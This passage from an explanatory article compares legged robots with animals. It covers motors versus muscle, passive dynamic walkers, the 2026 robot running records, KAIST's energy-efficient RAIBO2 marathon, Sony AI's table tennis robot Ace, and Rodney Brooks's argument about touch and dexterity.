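Adding gears and a spring makes the motor's lead over muscle much smaller. The device with the most torque per kilogram in the supplement, an artificial ankle from MIT, produces 164 newton-metres and 329 watts per kilogram. Human ankle muscles produce about 120 newton-metres per kilogram, and human knee muscles about 117 watts per kilogram. The artificial ankle exceeds both figures, but by less than a factor of three. The human power figure also comes from tests lasting several minutes, while the motor's is a maximum. Electric motors work badly at the size of an insect, so robots that small use crystals that bend under a voltage. These produce as much power as muscle but often less torque.

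**Sensing.** Eyes and electronic detectors can both respond to a single photon, and a good phone camera has about as many pixels as a human eye has light receptors. Artificial strain gauges are far more sensitive than any touch receptor. But animals have many more sensors. The review lists about 200,000 touch receptors in a person, while the supplement lists 20,000. A typical robot has fewer than 100 joint-position sensors.

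**Control.** According to Burden and colleagues, signals take at least 1,000 times as long in nerves as in a network cable. That ratio fits InfiniBand, which connects computers in large clusters, but EtherCAT, a standard made for controlling machinery, can update 100 motors in 0.1 milliseconds, about 80 times faster than the fastest nerve can carry a signal the length of a human leg. Transmission is also only part of a runner's latency, the full delay between an event and the response to it. In the balance experiment by Zelei and colleagues, people took 157 milliseconds on average to respond to a lean, and a metre of the fastest nerve accounts for only about 8 milliseconds of that.

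Nor does balancing require much information. The supplement includes a theorem about the minimum needed to keep an inverted pendulum upright, which is the same problem as a standing body:

bits needed per reading = log₂(1 + *d*√(*g*/*l*))

Here *d* is the time between readings, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *l* is the length of the leg. With frequent readings, a one-metre leg needs about 4.5 bits per second and a cockroach's leg about 32. A single nerve fibre can carry up to 1,000. Running over rough ground with imprecise sensors must take far more than these minimum rates, but nerves have plenty of spare capacity.

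The comparison of brains with computers is the weakest of the five. Burden and colleagues used neuromorphic chips, which imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells. The largest had as many artificial neurons as a cockroach has real ones, but only about a fortieth of the connections. They left out ordinary processors, which most of the robots ran on, because nobody knows how many transistors equal one neuron. It is also unclear how large a brain an animal needs to run. One parasitic wasp flies, feeds and finds its hosts with fewer than 400 neurons, and Burden thinks it would be hard to balance a pendulum upright with the same number.

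### The case for integration

Burden and colleagues conclude that engineered parts match or beat biological ones with few exceptions, but the exceptions are important. Fat could explain the animals' range, the torque of their muscles could explain their agility, and their many sensors could explain their robustness. Larger brains might help with all three. Burden and colleagues accept that these differences explain part of the gap between robots and animals, and Burden adds that fat does explain why animals go farther if refuelling is impossible.

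Burden and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that parts don't explain most of the gap. In it, engineers build a runner from the best biological and engineered parts, with fat for fuel, a carbon-fibre frame, muscles, sensors all over its body, fast cables and an enormous neural network. They build it in a simulation where nothing breaks, every joint produces exactly the torque it should, and the controller knows the body's position and speed perfectly. Burden and colleagues suspect that roboticists still could not make it as agile or robust as a real animal. If so, the main problem must be that engineers don't know how to combine and control the parts.

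The authors did not run this simulation, so their central conclusion depends on a guess, though an informed one that was reasonable in 2024. They use "integration" to mean both the design of a body and the search for a good control policy, and the thought experiment cannot separate the two. A better way of finding policies could close much of the gap with existing bodies if good policies were the main thing missing, but not if the bodies were at fault.

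They name four obstacles to integration:

- Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, which makes it hard to improve them systematically.
- Improving one part can limit another, so designs involve trade-offs.
- Combined parts can behave in ways that nobody could predict from the parts alone, which the authors call emergence.
- There are too many combinations to test. A robot with 20 design choices and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible versions, an example of what mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality.

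Real robots provide better evidence for the integration argument than the imaginary one. The actuators of HAMR, a small robot modelled on a cockroach, produce more than 300 watts per kilogram on their own but only 38 when moving its legs, because the legs vibrate much more slowly. Its successor, HAMR-Jr, gets 160 watts per kilogram, about three times as much as a cockroach's leg muscle. Yet Kaushik Jayaram, who co-wrote the review, says in CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* that HAMR-Jr runs fast forwards and backwards but does less well sideways or over bumps.

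Ranger is an even clearer case. Its cost of transport fell from 1.6 in 2006 to 0.19 in 2011, an eightfold improvement. Bhounsule and colleagues think that up to a factor of four may have come from fixing electronic faults, which they found when the robot used more energy than their simulation predicted. One fault came from a figure in the motors' data sheet that was correct only at low frequencies. The controller switched the current at high frequencies, so the motor and controller wasted power together even though each worked. Ranger's more efficient settings were also less robust. They worked only on a flat linoleum floor, while the settings for the 65-kilometre walk could cope with slopes of about one degree and bumps of a few millimetres.

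Burden and colleagues recommend that engineers develop small groups of parts together, such as the motor, spring, sensor and basic controller for one joint. Jayaram compares such a group to a thigh muscle, which burns its own fuel, moves the leg and contains nerve cells that sense what is happening to it.

### Walking with little or no control

Some machines need very little control because the mechanics of their bodies produce part of the motion. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without a motor, sensor or computer. McGeer started from a walking toy and followed the Wright brothers' method of mastering gliders before adding an engine.

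A wagon wheel without its rim shows how this works. As it rolls downhill, it tips from one spoke to the next and loses energy whenever a spoke hits the ground. If all its weight is at the hub,

speed after impact = speed before impact × cos(angle between spokes)

When the angle between spokes is 0.6 radians (34 degrees), about the angle between a person's legs at the end of a step, the wheel keeps 83% of its speed and 68% of its energy of motion after each impact. Gravity then adds the same amount of energy at every step, however fast the wheel is going. A wheel going too fast therefore loses more energy than it gains and slows down, while one going too slowly speeds up, provided it can still tip over the next spoke. This correction happens without any measurement of speed. Any surplus energy shrinks to 68% of its previous value with each step, and to about a tenth of its original value after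 six steps.

McGeer's walker has two stiff legs and curved feet in place of the spokes. While one leg rolls over its foot, the other swings forward like a pendulum and lands as the next spoke. After a few steps on a 2.5% slope, the test machine settled into a steady walk at 0.46 metres per second. Movement can even provide the stability. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes a walker that falls over in every standing position but stays upright while it walks.

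Such a machine needs another source of energy to walk on level ground. *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that use a small amount of power instead of a slope. One, from Cornell, uses a motor to compress a spring, which pushes off from the back ankle as the front foot lands. Its control program has 68 lines, and its sensors supply about 20 bits of information per step. Its cost of transport was 0.2, compared with an estimated 3.2 for Honda's ASIMO, a humanoid that controlled all its joints throughout the stride. But ASIMO could also turn and climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could only walk forwards. Even when the Cornell robot was working well, about 70% of attempts to start it failed.

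A robot from Delft used only about six bits of sensor information per second. The third robot, from MIT, learned to walk on level ground within minutes through reinforcement learning on its own body. Its cost of transport was 10.5, mainly because it was light and slow but carried a powerful computer. A body that is easy to control therefore does not guarantee low energy use.

The later robot Ranger relies more on active control. It has no knees, and its four legs move in two pairs, so it is unlikely to fall sideways. Once per step, as the supporting leg passes upright, the controller checks the robot's speed. If Ranger is going too fast, it takes a longer step so that the next impact absorbs more energy. If it is going too slowly, it pushes off harder. Without these corrections, the most efficient version of its walk ended in a fall within a few steps. Ranger also relied on a person to steer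 it by radio.

Bhounsule and colleagues see little evidence that passive stability could make a practical robot reliable, or that it explains how people stay upright. This qualifies an earlier paper by Collins, Ruina and colleagues. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005) took the robots' natural-looking gait as further evidence that passive motion matters in human walking. Andy Ruina worked on both papers, and they are compatible because passive motion may save a walker much of its energy even if active corrections keep it upright.

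### Copying biology or using the same physics?

These walkers look strikingly human, but their designers took more from toys and gliders than from anatomy. One exception is the Cornell robot, whose builders thought the human proportions of its thighs and lower legs were important for its passive motion. The rest of the resemblance comes mostly from physics. A leg that pivots over a foot and then swings from a hip behaves much like a pendulum, whether it is made of aluminium or muscle and bone.

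McGeer also measured how his own walking differed from that of a simple passive walker. His leg took about 1.4 seconds to swing back and forth when he let it hang freely, but his steps took only 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, or 36% to 39% of a full swing. In a simple passive walker, a step takes 65% of a full swing. McGeer's muscles must have been driving his leg forward much faster than gravity alone would have.

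People may still control their legs in a way that uses these mechanics. *A muscle-reflex model that encodes principles of legged mechanics* (Geyer and Herr, 2010) simulated a human body whose muscles respond through simple reflexes. The model settled into a walk with human-like leg movements and tolerated some ground disturbances. This makes reflexes a plausible explanation of human walking, though people may produce the same movements by a different method.

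Passive walkers therefore support the view that a machine and an animal need to share only a principle. McGeer's equations for that principle predicted his machine's gait fairly well once he allowed for friction. But the equations describe steady walking on a smooth surface. They don't explain how a cockroach runs over rubble or how a cheetah turns, and robots were furthest behind animals at these kinds of movement.

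### Evolution's head start

Animals have also had far longer to improve. Burden and colleagues estimate that there have been between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations of animals as of robots. They put the number of humans who have ever lived at 1,000 times the number of robots of all kinds, and the number of insects at perhaps a quintillion (10¹⁸) times the number of robots. Individual animals also get more practice. Someone who walks 10,000 steps a day takes more than 100 million in 30 years, while the robot Ranger took 186,076 on its record walk.

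These numbers help to explain why animals run so well, but they are a poor guide to how long engineers will need. Evolution has no plan, each new version of an animal has to survive, and cheetahs can't inherit an improvement that evolved in cockroaches. Engineers can test a design that fails, copy one robot's improvements to others and combine what many robots learn. Burden and colleagues were optimistic that legged robots would "someday outrun animals", but they did not predict when.

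## How did robots come to outrun people in 2026?

Two years after that forecast, robots beat the best human times over a half-marathon and over 100 metres. On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won Beijing's half-marathon for robots in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before, was 57 minutes 20 seconds. Lightning averaged about 7.0 metres per second and Kiplimo 6.1. The 2025 winner of the robot race took 2 hours 40 minutes, and only six of the 21 robots finished that year, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

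Robots beat the human 100-metre record in August at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a robot from the company X-Humanoid ran the distance in 9.39 seconds on the opening day. Usain Bolt's record, set in 2009, is 9.58. Three days later the company's Tiangong Ultra ran 8.86 seconds, and Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) reports that it won the final the next evening in 8.64. That is an average of 11.6 metres per second, compared with Bolt's 10.4. The winning robot's time over 400 metres fell from 88 seconds in 2025 to 38.15 in 2026, almost five seconds faster than the human record of 43.03.

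### Long legs, light feet and cool motors

Honor took Lightning's proportions from people. Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that the team had modelled the robot on outstanding athletes and given it legs about 95 centimetres long, which is more than half its height. When a leg swings from the hip, the foot's speed equals the hip's turning speed multiplied by the leg's length, so a robot with longer legs can run faster at the same motor speed. Honor lengthened the legs by another 10 centimetres before the August games, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). If the hips could still turn as fast, the change would have raised foot speed by about a tenth. But longer legs are harder to swing, which is one reason the fastest robots have very large motors at the hip and knee.

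The same robots have light shins and feet, and arms just big enough to balance the swing of the legs. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, explains in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that a runner loses energy every time a foot hits the ground, and a lighter foot loses less. A rough calculation shows how much energy is involved. If a foot is still on the ground for half of each stride, it has to average twice the runner's speed for the other half. At Lightning's pace this is 14 metres per second, and each kilogram moving at that speed carries about 98 joules. The motors have to supply this energy at every stride, and whatever they haven't recovered by the time the foot lands is wasted. Horses and greyhounds also carry most of their leg muscle high up, with little weight near the ground. This arrangement saves energy whether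 a designer starts from an animal or from the equation.

Heat was the bigger obstacle over long distances. A motor produces torque by passing current through copper windings, and the current heats them:

heat produced = (torque ÷ motor constant)²

The motor constant measures how much torque a motor produces for the heat it gives off. Doubling the torque quadruples the heat. In *RAIBO2*, Lee, Youm and colleagues (2025) describe a motor in a four-legged robot built at KAIST, a South Korean university. The motor can sustain 3.9 newton-metres of torque, which produces 20 watts of heat when calculated from the motor constant. At its peak of 12.7 newton-metres, the calculated heat is 213 watts, and the actual heat is higher because the motor's iron becomes less effective at high currents.

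A robot can therefore use its motors' full strength for a few seconds but not for an hour. Ding says that motors had long been good enough for short runs but that cooling limited longer ones. Honor cooled its motors by pumping liquid past them, using a system adapted from its phones. The 2024 comparison of parts should be interpreted differently as a result, because it compared the maximum power of motors with the power muscles can sustain for minutes, and better cooling brings a motor's sustained power closer to its maximum. People also use liquid to stay cool, since blood carries heat to the skin and sweat removes it, but Honor's engineers didn't need to know this to design their system.

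### Learning to run in simulation

Alan Fern of Oregon State University helped build Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021 after training in simulation. Fern sees no scientific advance in the Beijing half-marathon. Robots like Lightning were probably trained the same way as Cassie, and Fern credits the improvement to engineering and investment. Jonathan Hurst, who co-created Cassie, points out that teams around the world can now reproduce this approach at a fraction of the cost.

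Honor has said less about its training than the KAIST team, whose robot, RAIBO2, learned its gait by reinforcement learning. A neural network controls RAIBO2 by setting a target position for each of 12 joints a hundred times a second. The network receives the tilt and rotation of the body, the positions and speeds of the joints, and its own previous commands, but no picture of the ground.

During training, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward the robot can expect from its current situation. The training program uses these estimates to identify which actions turned out better than expected. The finished robot does not use the critic, so the critic can receive facts that the real robot could not measure, such as the shape of the terrain and the force under each foot. The simulated robot started each attempt in a random posture and motion, so it had to learn to recover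 its balance. It practised on slopes, steps, stairs and pipes that became more difficult as it improved. Lee and colleagues also simulated sensor noise and joint friction, because a policy trained only with perfect parts tends to fail on real ones.

The choice of rewards shaped the robot's gait, so nobody had to specify how each leg should move. The robot was rewarded for following speed commands and moving naturally, and penalized for landing its feet hard or drawing high currents.

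### What help did the record-breakers have?

More than 100 teams entered the half-marathon. People remotely piloted about 62% of the robots, while Lightning navigated by itself. A remotely controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but the scoring rules favoured autonomous entries.

The robots' other outside support is harder to dismiss. They all ran on a dedicated course that they had rehearsed, with support crews behind them. Fern accepts that Lightning was autonomous for this task, but compares it to an early self-driving car that could only follow its lane. Near the end, Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and people helped it up. Range is the distance a runner covers on its own, so Lightning's range that day was slightly less than a half-marathon. Its speed up to the barricade was still remarkable.

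It is unclear whether Lightning got a fresh battery during the race. Its two batteries can be swapped without a shutdown, according to Caixin Global (2026). In *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* (Krywko, 2026), Katie Byl, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says the humanoids racing in China needed several swaps from what she calls a "mobile pit crew", though she does not single out Lightning. The speed record would stand even with a swap, but the 50:26 run would then not show how far the robot could go on one charge.

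A 100-metre race is too short for battery swaps and is run on a straight indoor track. The sprinters' main support was a padded wall behind the finish. Randolph (2026), in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, describes how most of them crashed into it on the first day and one caught fire. The robot that ran 8.86 seconds also hit the barrier and fell, with sparks coming from its waist. After the final, several robots collapsed and some left on stretchers. The wall meant that engineers could race a robot that had no safe way of stopping, but it does not make the times unfair, because human sprinters don't slow down before the line either.

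### A marathon on one charge

RAIBO2 had less help of this kind. On 17 November 2024 it ran the Sangju Dried Persimmon Marathon, a race on public roads in South Korea, in 4 hours 19 minutes 52 seconds without recharging or swapping its battery. The KAIST team published its account in *Nature* in September 2026. The robot averaged about 2.7 metres per second, slightly faster than a typical human marathon runner. The course climbed 286 metres in total and had slippery, leaf-covered stretches. Lee and colleagues put the steepest slope at 18.4 degrees, though the laboratory's website, KAIST RAILAB, mentions slopes of up to 10 degrees.

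The team began by measuring where a running robot's energy goes. A robot running at a steady speed on level ground gains no kinetic or potential energy, so all the power it uses is wasted. RAIBO2 used about 300 watts at 3 metres per second.

| Where the energy went | Watts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in the motors' copper windings | 120.6 | 40% |
| Circuits that drive the motors | 81.3 | 27% |
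| Friction in the gears | 40.0 | 13% |
| Computer, sensors and power distribution | 28.7 | 10% |
| Feet hitting the ground | 19.3 | 6% |
| Slipping and other mechanical losses | 8.8 | 3% |
| Magnetic losses in the motors' iron | 1.0 | under 1% |

The motors and their circuits therefore lost two-thirds of the energy as heat. Higher gearing would reduce this loss, because the motor would need less torque to hold the robot up, but it would also make the leg harder to push backwards and increase the energy lost at each footfall. Straighter legs would also reduce the torque, by bringing the robot's weight more closely in line with its joints. However, the robot could not run steadily at 3 metres per second with its legs beyond 86% of full extension.

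The choice of gears shows how closely the parts depended on each other. The knee needed a peak torque of 90 newton-metres and the motor could produce 12.7, so the gears had to multiply torque by at least 7.09. The joint also had to turn at 191 revolutions per minute, and the motor's rated speed was 1,400, so the ratio could not exceed about 7.3. Lee and colleagues built gears with a ratio of 7.15. They also lightened the legs, redesigned the motor circuits and trained the policy to avoid the losses they had measured.

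This is better evidence for Burden and colleagues' integration argument than their own thought experiment, because the KAIST team built the robot and measured the result. But it does not show how much of the gain came from designing everything together. Some of the improvements, such as thicker copper in the circuit boards, would have helped almost any robot.

RAIBO2 also reuses energy from each step as animals do, though with different parts. When a foot lands, the leg gives way like a spring and its motors work as generators, absorbing energy that the robot then uses to push off, much as an animal's tendons do. The motors recover energy on downhill stretches as well, although the hills used little of the battery's energy. Lifting a 45-kilogram robot by 286 metres takes 35 watt-hours, less than 3% of what RAIBO2 used in the race.

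### Did it use less energy than a person?

The robot weighed 45 kilograms in the marathon, when it carried its larger battery, and its cost of transport was 0.248. Lee and colleagues compare this with 0.37 for a person. The energy for the whole distance is the cost of transport multiplied by *mgd*:

RAIBO2: 0.248 × 45 × 9.81 × 42,195 = 4.6 million joules, or 1.28 kWh

70-kilogram runner: 0.37 × 70 × 9.81 × 42,195 = 10.7 million joules, or 2.98 kWh

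The first result matches the 1,280 watt-hours the team measured. The runner uses 2.3 times as much energy as the robot, but much of that difference comes from the runner's greater weight. Per kilogram, the runner uses about 1.5 times as much.

The human figure is less certain than the robot's. Lee and colleagues don't say what speed or gait it represents, and one of the studies they cite for their comparison measured walking. A common rule of thumb, that running takes one kilocalorie per kilogram per kilometre, gives a cost of transport of 0.43, or 3.4 kWh for the marathon. Even a walking person, at about 0.3, uses more energy for their weight than RAIBO2 did, so the robot is more efficient whichever figure is right. The comparison leaves out the energy lost in generating the robot's electricity and in producing the runner's food.

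RAIBO2's achievement was to combine low energy use with a running pace on an ordinary road. Ranger had already done better than a person on energy use, but at walking pace on a smooth floor, and Xingzhe No.1 had walked much farther on one charge indoors. RAIBO2 finished with over a third of its charge left, and the team estimates that it could have covered 67 kilometres. At the same pace, that would take less than seven hours, under a quarter of the time Ranger needed for a similar distance.

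RAIBO2 could not find its own way, and Byl describes it as "running blind". It carried a camera but had no software to interpret the road, so a person steered it remotely. The laboratory lists a controller, a camera operator and someone for crowd support, who worked in 10-kilometre stretches. Choongin Lee, who led the study, expects more autonomy to use more power. Every additional 30 watts of computing would use 130 watt-hours over a run of this length, about a tenth of the energy the robot used.

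| Outside support | Lightning, half-marathon | Tiangong Ultra, 100 m | RAIBO2, marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Mapped and rehearsed | Straight track with a padded wall | Public road |
| Steering | Autonomous | Unclear | Remote, by a person |
| Battery swaps | Possible, unconfirmed | None | None |
| Crew | Followed the robot | Carried robots off afterwards | Ran alongside |
| Help after a fall | Yes, near the finish | Only after the race | None reported |

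No robot in the table did everything a human marathon runner does without help. Lightning steered itself but needed help to finish, and RAIBO2 finished on one battery but needed a person to choose its path.

### Range, agility and robustness

Range improved most clearly of the three measures Burden and colleagues used, because of RAIBO2. Lightning extended how far a robot can run fast, though its fall and its batteries qualify that result.

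Robots became more agile in some respects. They got much faster in a straight line, and Tiangong Ultra cleared 2.88 metres in a standing high jump, compared with the human record of 2.45 metres with a run-up. But a sprint does not test turning or crossing awkward surfaces. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the 8.86-second run a significant milestone because balancing, handling impacts and staying in control all become harder at speed. He adds that the fall afterwards raises harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely and recover from mistakes. People are also slow sprinters compared with many animals. A greyhound can exceed 17 metres per second and would easily beat any of these robots.

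The evidence on robustness is mixed. Many of the 2025 half-marathon robots broke down, while the 2026 machines mostly held together for the whole distance, which Ding considers a real achievement. That shows robustness to wear, but a robust runner must also cope with changes around it, and Lightning's collision with a barricade on a course it knew is not encouraging. *42.195km 마라톤 완주 로봇, 이젠 상용화로 간다* (정, 2026) reports that RAIBO2 is a hand-built research robot and that a commercial version would still need protection against water, dust and shocks.

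Robots had already made progress on rough ground by other means. In 2022 ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (Kim, Oh and colleagues at KAIST, 2025) describes a robot called Raibo that ran across stepping stones at 4 metres per second and jumped a gap of 1.3 metres. Raibo's program chooses footholds by simulating possible steps before the robot takes them. It therefore needs a good model of the obstacles ahead, which is easier to get for stepping stones than for loose rubble or undergrowth.

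The 2026 races add little to this. The Beijing half-marathon course included more than ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), but the teams had rehearsed it. RAIBO2 ran mostly on asphalt, and Lee and colleagues say that stairs and mountains will require a policy that accounts for the terrain ahead. They had trained their policy on stairs in simulation, so the difficulty is crossing such ground efficiently as well as staying upright.

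It is also hard to tell how far robots still lag behind animals on such ground, because there is no standard course for timing a robot against a dog or a goat. Fern suggests a more informative test than another race, in which a robot would have to get through an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone. None of the robots at the Beijing half-marathon attempted anything like this.

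## Can machines match skilled, adaptive movement without animal senses?

Table tennis tests adaptive movement because an opponent chooses the speed, spin and direction of every ball, trying to make it impossible to return. The ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and spin more than 160 times a second. Engineers have built robots to play the game since 1983. In 2026, Ace, a robot from Sony AI, won matches against professionals. It has no skin, muscles or inner ear, and it sees through cameras around the court.

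### One shot from ball to racket

Nine of these cameras take 200 pictures a second. A computer compares where the ball appears from different angles and calculates its position to within millimetres, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). A ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 centimetres between pictures, so the computer gets about 27 positions over the length of the table.

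Spin is harder to measure. A mark on a ball that spins 160 times a second makes four-fifths of a turn between one picture and the next, which looks the same as a fifth of a turn the other way. Confusing the two would ruin the return, because spin curves the ball's flight and changes its bounce. Ace measures spin with three event-based sensors, in which each pixel sends a signal as soon as its brightness changes rather than once per picture. Moving mirrors and a telephoto lens keep each sensor pointed at the ball, as Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes. The system can measure spin up to 700 times a second, and at that rate the same ball makes less than a quarter of a turn between measurements.

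The program then picks a skill for the coming shot and passes it to a neural network that controls the arm. The arm has two sliding joints and six rotating ones, and can hit the ball at up to 19.6 metres per second. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports a control rate of 1,000 cycles a second, so the network can correct a swing that has already begun. In one filmed rally, the ball clipped the net and changed course, and Ace adjusted its swing in time. Balls like that are rare and hard to simulate, which suggests that the network had learned something more general than a list of shots.

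Ace learned to rally by reinforcement learning in simulation, using situations that Sony's team took from recordings of human play. A critic network with perfect information guided the training, as one did for the marathon robot RAIBO2. Peter Dürr, who led the project, had doubted that this method would work on a physical machine, but the policy worked on the real arm without further training.

### How much faster does Ace react?

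The version of Ace that Sony's team described in *Nature* in April 2026 took 10.2 milliseconds to detect the ball. Its total latency was 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite human player.

A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in 20.2 milliseconds. In 230 milliseconds it would travel 4.6 metres without air resistance, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of a table. A person who waited to see the ball leave the opponent's racket before reacting would often be too late, so good players start early and use the opponent's movements and habits to predict the shot. Ace reacts quickly enough to wait until it has seen the ball leave the racket.

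The ratio of about 11 to 1 slightly overstates the machine's advantage, because a person's reaction time includes choosing what to do, while Ace's program selects its skill for the shot without considering the opponent. The advantage is still large, but it comes from shortcuts that no human player has. Ace also relies on cameras outside its body, and its arm couldn't play at all at a table without them.

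### The results

In April 2025 Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players. These players had played for more than ten years and trained around 20 hours a week, according to heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. Ace also lost to two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, winning one game across the two matches, Gizmodo reports. In December 2025 it won one of two matches against professionals.

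Between February and April 2026 it played eight more professionals in best-of-three matches. The results in the table come from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). The rankings come from separate lists for men and women.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Share of matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | 100% | No |
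| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

Ace beat seven of the eight at least once, but it did not consistently beat Ono, Ryuzaki or Igarashi. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, whose stronger serves and greater power could break through its defence. The results fit her guess about women better than her guess about men, because none of those three men has ever ranked above 99th.

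The format also helped the robot somewhat. Every opponent was new to Ace, and best-of-three matches leave little time to learn how it plays. Hirano found it hard to read because it stops before it hits and shows no discouragement she could exploit. Some games finished 11–10, so a single point apparently decided games tied at 10–10, although the international rules require a two-point lead. Only Shiomi faced Ace on two dates, and she did worse the second time. That might mean familiarity doesn't help, or that Ace had improved in the three weeks between.

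### Who did the adapting?

Sony's team changed the robot's software and hardware between April 2025 and the 2026 matches. They roughly doubled the size of the network that controls the arm, to about 4.5 million connections, and made the critic eight times larger. They replaced a collection of separate networks with one that could combine three directions with three kinds of spin. The team used a better search method to find new serves, then tested them in simulation with many slightly different ball tosses so that fewer would fail on the real robot. They also made the arm more than 4 kilograms lighter and fitted stronger motors at two joints. Ball detection time fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5, and a fast ball travels 3 centimetres in the time saved.

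Some of the changes came directly from playing stronger people. The team added shots from earlier matches to the training set and gave the policy an extra reward for moving early to where it would meet the ball, since professionals leave less time to react. The team also corrected the simulated physics. Dürr recalls that as opponents hit harder, real smashes stayed in the air longer than the model predicted, because it overestimated drag at high speed.

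Ace adapts during a shot by correcting its swing as new measurements arrive. Between matches, its engineers find flaws, fix the simulator and train it again. Hardly anything adapts from one rally or game to the next, whereas a person can work out over several games that an opponent struggles with long serves to one corner. The connections in Ace's network stay fixed during a match, so it lacks the separate ability to learn during use, called continual learning. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, distinguishes the skill of a single stroke from the tactics of a rally and the strategy of a match, and acknowledges that Sony AI put most of its reinforcement learning into skill.

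Ace therefore matches professionals at returning difficult balls, using senses quite unlike theirs, but it has limits with heavy spin. In the 2025 matches it returned over 75% of balls with up to about 72 turns of spin per second, but that range reaches less than half the fastest spin in the sport. By 2026 its shots were as fast as the professionals', but it still couldn't match their heaviest spin.

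### Brooks's case for touch

A racket touches the ball for about a thousandth of a second, so sight supplies nearly everything Ace needs. But hands hold on to things, and the fingers hide much of what matters from view. The best-known argument that robots need an animal sense to handle objects is Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks has worked on robot hands since the 1970s, and one of his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, which he acknowledges.

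Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded at turning speech into text, labelling images and generating language after engineers put the data into a form that kept what people need to understand it. People usually describe these successes as networks learning everything from data. But speech systems split sound into bands of frequencies, using methods from telephone engineering. Engineers based the layout of image networks on the visual cortex, and language models receive text already cut into words and parts of words. Engineers have no established way to record, store or play back touch sensations. Yet Figure and Tesla, two companies that build humanoid robots, planned to train them mainly on video of people using their hands, which doesn't record force.

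His main evidence that touch matters is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

Brooks adds that the companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical policy converts current sensor readings directly into the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

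The match experiment is good evidence of how people light a match but weaker evidence of what the task requires. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life, then lost feeling in them and had no time to relearn the task, yet she still lit the match. A machine that never had a sense of touch could have learned another method from the start. The analogy with earlier successes is also incomplete, because later image networks dropped most of the layout taken from the visual cortex and learned from more data instead. Brooks's stronger point is that a robot that has to control force needs information about force, which a video of someone else's hands doesn't provide.

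### Seeing force instead of feeling it

A test of this came within three months. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had set robots 15 household challenges, from opening doors to peeling an orange. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson explained that folding laundry happened to suit existing methods, and that robots would need new techniques to become generally useful. Brooks cited the challenges as a fair measure of what robots couldn't do.

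Physical Intelligence then attempted the tasks on the list using robots with simple grippers and no force sensors. People operated the robots remotely through each task, for under nine hours in most cases, and engineers used the recordings to adapt a general model already trained on many other robot tasks. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. On average, they completed a task in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through. A model that began with training on images and text but not on robot tasks completed none and got 9% of the way through.

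Holson had expected the key and peanut butter challenges to require a sense of force. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* lists 11 of the 15 challenges as done and quotes him saying he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A camera on the robot's wrist records the rubber on the fingers bending or the knife pressing into the bread. From how far the rubber or bread deforms, the network can infer the force that a fingertip would feel directly.

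Physical Intelligence attributes its two failures among the hardest tasks to the shape of the gripper, which was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. But a 52% success rate is far below what anyone would accept from a person, and Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, sock or lighting. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. They also suspect that Physical Intelligence trained it on those particular locks, since it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole.

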